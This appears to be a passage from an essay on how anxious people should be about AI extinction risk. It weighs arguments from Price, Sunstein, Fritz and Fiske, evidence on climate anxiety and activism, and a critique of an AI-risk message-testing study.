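Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. Criminal courts similarly put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

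As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is 38,000 times as high. (A flight and a century are hardly comparable units, but changing the unit would not close a gap of that size.)

Some critics object that nobody has a well-founded probability for this comparison. Price replies that decision-makers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, neither NASA's managers nor its engineers had a long series of launches from which to calculate the risk. The managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

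Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster could justify almost anything. By this reasoning, someone should hand over their wallet to a stranger who threatens to destroy a trillion worlds. Price agrees that this worry is reasonable in general, but replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection if the estimates deserve some trust, but Geoffrey Hinton's remark about wild guesses is a reason to doubt that they do.

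### What death counts leave out

Defenders of public concern also argue that experts measure risk too narrowly. Paul Slovic held that laypeople's idea of risk is richer than a count of expected deaths, because it includes whether people accepted the risk voluntarily, whether anyone can control it and whether it threatens future generations. The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further and treats emotions as a source of moral insight, since fear or indignation can alert people to unfairness that a calculation would leave out. For example, indignation might be fitting if a few companies put everyone's lives at risk without asking, even if the probability of harm is low.

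Sunstein is more sceptical, because strong feelings often come from factual mistakes, and a government that follows them may spend money on a minor danger and neglect one that kills more people. Correcting a person's numbers is one way to tell whether her objection rests on a mistake or a value. If she stops objecting to a nuclear plant after learning how few people such plants have killed, she was mostly concerned about deaths, but if she still objects because nobody asked the people who live nearby, she was concerned about consent. Indignation about consent is different from anxiety about dying, so it can't justify that anxiety in a reader.

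The contrast between calm experts and frightened laypeople doesn't fit AI very well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and whether the public was more or less pessimistic than either group depended on the question format.

### Where the two sides disagree

Sunstein and Price disagree mostly about which dangers have tiny probabilities, and how much evidence it takes to establish that. Sunstein accepts in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people can neglect looming disasters, and Price doesn't claim that every frightening story deserves belief. Sunstein could hardly describe concern about a 5% chance of extinction this century as probability neglect, and Price's aviation standard would allow people to ignore a chance of one in a trillion.

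Neither position settles how anxious a private person should be. Price's threshold is for giving a danger serious attention, which does not require fear. An air-safety inspector, for example, can think about one-in-ten-million failures all day without being afraid.

Familiar risks give a rough idea of how much anxiety is proportionate. A yearly risk of 1%, which Evan Hubinger's estimate implies, is close to the chance that an American woman in her early sixties will die in the next year. Most people think she should see her doctor and write a will, but few think she should live in dread. A 0.1% risk per decade is about 0.01% a year, similar to an average American's risk of dying on the road. Extinction would also kill everyone a person loves, so it warrants somewhat stronger feelings than her own death alone would. Still, anxiety that fills most of a 30-year-old's days would be hard to call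 proportionate at either level of risk.

### A danger the person cannot affect

According to Fritz, Kurth adds the condition that anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to assess the threat further and take steps to reduce her exposure to it. Fritz rejects this condition. If Kurth is right, anxiety about extinction would be unfitting for most newspaper readers.

In Fritz's counterexample, a man trapped behind an unbreakable transparent barrier watches a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. He can do nothing, but something would be wrong if he gave the danger his full attention and felt perfectly calm. In this case, Fritz seems right that powerlessness makes anxiety less useful without making it less fitting.

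Fiske argued that ordinary Americans during the Cold War were not irrational to stay relatively unworried and inactive about nuclear war if they were right that their activism would have no effect, and that nobody really knew whether citizens could help prevent such a war. This is a good defence of doing nothing and of not cultivating a worry that would achieve nothing, but it does not show that nuclear war wasn't frightening.

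People are also rarely completely powerless. Fritz points out that an investor anxious about a stock market crash can't prevent it but can spread her investments. The pension saver can likewise choose savings that would help her in several different futures. Once she has done so, more anxiety would do her little good.

She might reply that even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would be worth eight lives on average, since there are about eight billion people. That could be a good moral reason to write to her representative, but it doesn't follow that lying awake is good for her. Fritz compares such reasoning to feeling sad on the subway in case a stranger takes pity and hands over a lot of money.

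### Giving up a child out of fear for the child

One person quoted by Kurth and Pihkala said "I really, really want to have kids" but didn't feel it was safe because of climate change. Anxiety is clearly useful here because she has a real decision to make. It could lead her to work out whether she fears that her child would die young or have a bad life.

Suppose a woman very much wants a child but fears the child would die early, and the risk of extinction is a steady 10% per decade. A child who would otherwise live to 80 would have an 83% chance of reaching 18 and would live about 54 years on average. Americans born in 1900 could expect to live about 47 years, and hardly anyone thinks their parents were wrong to have them. If a short life can be good, a 10% risk per decade is a weak reason for her not to have a child. But at 50% per decade, the child would have a 29% chance of reaching 18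 and would live about 14 years on average, so her decision depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can make precisely.

A woman's fear that her child would have a bad life raises a different problem. Many philosophers think we have a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no duty to create a happy one. On this view, the many futures in which her child would flourish can't outweigh the few in which the child would suffer terribly, so even a small risk might justify having no children. The usual objection is that any child might have a miserable life, so by the same reasoning nobody should ever have had children. A less extreme view also counts the good futures, so much depends on where the child would live and how well the family could protect it.

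No existing child loses anything if she decides against parenthood, so whether her decision is distorted depends on her own goals. If she cares more about never exposing a child to that risk than about being a mother, having no children may serve her goals even when the risk is small. If she wants a child above all and overestimates the danger, a decision not to have one is probably distorted. Her age also matters, because waiting at 40 may leave her unable to have a child. At 24 she can postpone the decision and learn more, so being sterilised out of fear would be much harder to justify than waiting.

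### Calm that comes from not thinking about it

Two people can be equally calm about nuclear war for different reasons. One has read about it, decided there is nothing more she can usefully do, and moved on. The other changes the subject whenever it comes up. A survey that asks how often they worry would get the same answer from both.

The first person's calm is easy to defend. Fritz describes a reader who finishes a book about historical atrocities and then distracts herself from her sadness. She keeps her beliefs about what happened, and staying sad would make her life worse. But the second person may never find out whether there was something she ought to do. Fritz mentions the view that a danger calls for anxiety only while a person is paying attention to it. He objects that a self-centred person could then escape the demand to feel distress about racial injustice by ignoring the injustice.

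Some calm people may have no hidden worry. Psychologists in the 1980s wrote of denial and "psychic numbing", but Fiske warned that people who feel urgency easily overestimate how many others secretly share it.

Whether a person stays calm after looking carefully at the evidence is a better test than how much they worry. After the event at Harvard, most of the newcomers raised their estimates of the risk from AI. Some of their earlier calm may have come from not having heard the arguments, although a persuasive speaker can also raise estimates too far. Sunstein suggests in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminders of cases where things went wrong can correct neglect. An alarming article might therefore make a reader's worry more proportionate to the danger if she had been avoiding the subject.

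### Whether anxious people do more

Defenders of alarming coverage often argue that fear makes people act. In survey data from 12,246 people in 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) found that people with more climate anxiety reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries and more activism in 12. They also had worse mental wellbeing in 31. Anxiety was therefore linked more consistently to worse wellbeing than to action, but these correlations don't show that it caused either.

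Kurth and Pihkala also object that measures of eco-anxiety often mix several emotions. One study counted people as anxious about climate change based partly on how guilty, ashamed and upset they felt. Guilt tends to make people want to make amends, so it might explain much of the behaviour that researchers attribute to anxiety. *Social support as coping mechanism* (2025) reports that seeking support from others accounts for part of the link between eco-anxiety and environmentally friendly behaviour. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* (2021) treats eco-anxiety as a generally healthy response to a threat, but warns that debilitating worry could lead to an anxiety disorder.

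The best causal evidence comes from a trial by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) with 59,440 people in 63 countries. It tested 11 short messages and exercises about climate change against a control group. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. The most successful exercises, neither of which relied mainly on gloom, raised belief in climate change by 2.3% and support for climate policies by 2.6%.

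The trial also included a tedious number-spotting task in which people could earn real trees for planting. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of it, and several, including the gloomy message, made them do less. Some participants may have done less because they were tired after the extra reading. But the results suggest that alarm is better at getting people to share a message than at getting them to work for the cause, at least in the few minutes after they read something alarming.

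The response to *The Day After* in 1983 was similar. Fiske reports that the film did not prompt a large number of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or the television networks. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups or rang a free telephone number, mainly to ask for information, which is the kind of inquiry Kurth would expect from anxiety. Fiske recommended that campaigners pair frightening messages with an action that ordinary people can take and have reason to think will work.

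### The AI message test

The main evidence on extinction by AI is the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where extinction was the weakest of six themes. The researchers wrote three messages per theme and showed each of the 1,063 respondents 15 sets of four messages. In each set, respondents picked the messages they found most and least compelling.

This method ranks the messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. Extinction could rank last whether all the messages were effective or none were. Nobody measured whether respondents signed a petition or how anxious they felt. Even the top-ranked theme may not produce much action, since people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics.

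Three messages are also few for a theme as broad as extinction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and one message could have lowered the average for extinction too. According to the paper's abstract, extinction was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The fieldwork took place in October 2025, almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the coverage that followed.

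The researchers, who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation, say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand policies against AI risks, including extinction. This interest doesn't make their ranking wrong, and campaigners have good reason to want an accurate one. But they were looking for messages that motivate people, and those may not leave people with well-founded beliefs. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be", and note that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. A campaign that follows this advice could win support for sensible laws and still leave parents more frightened of chatbots than the evidence warrants.
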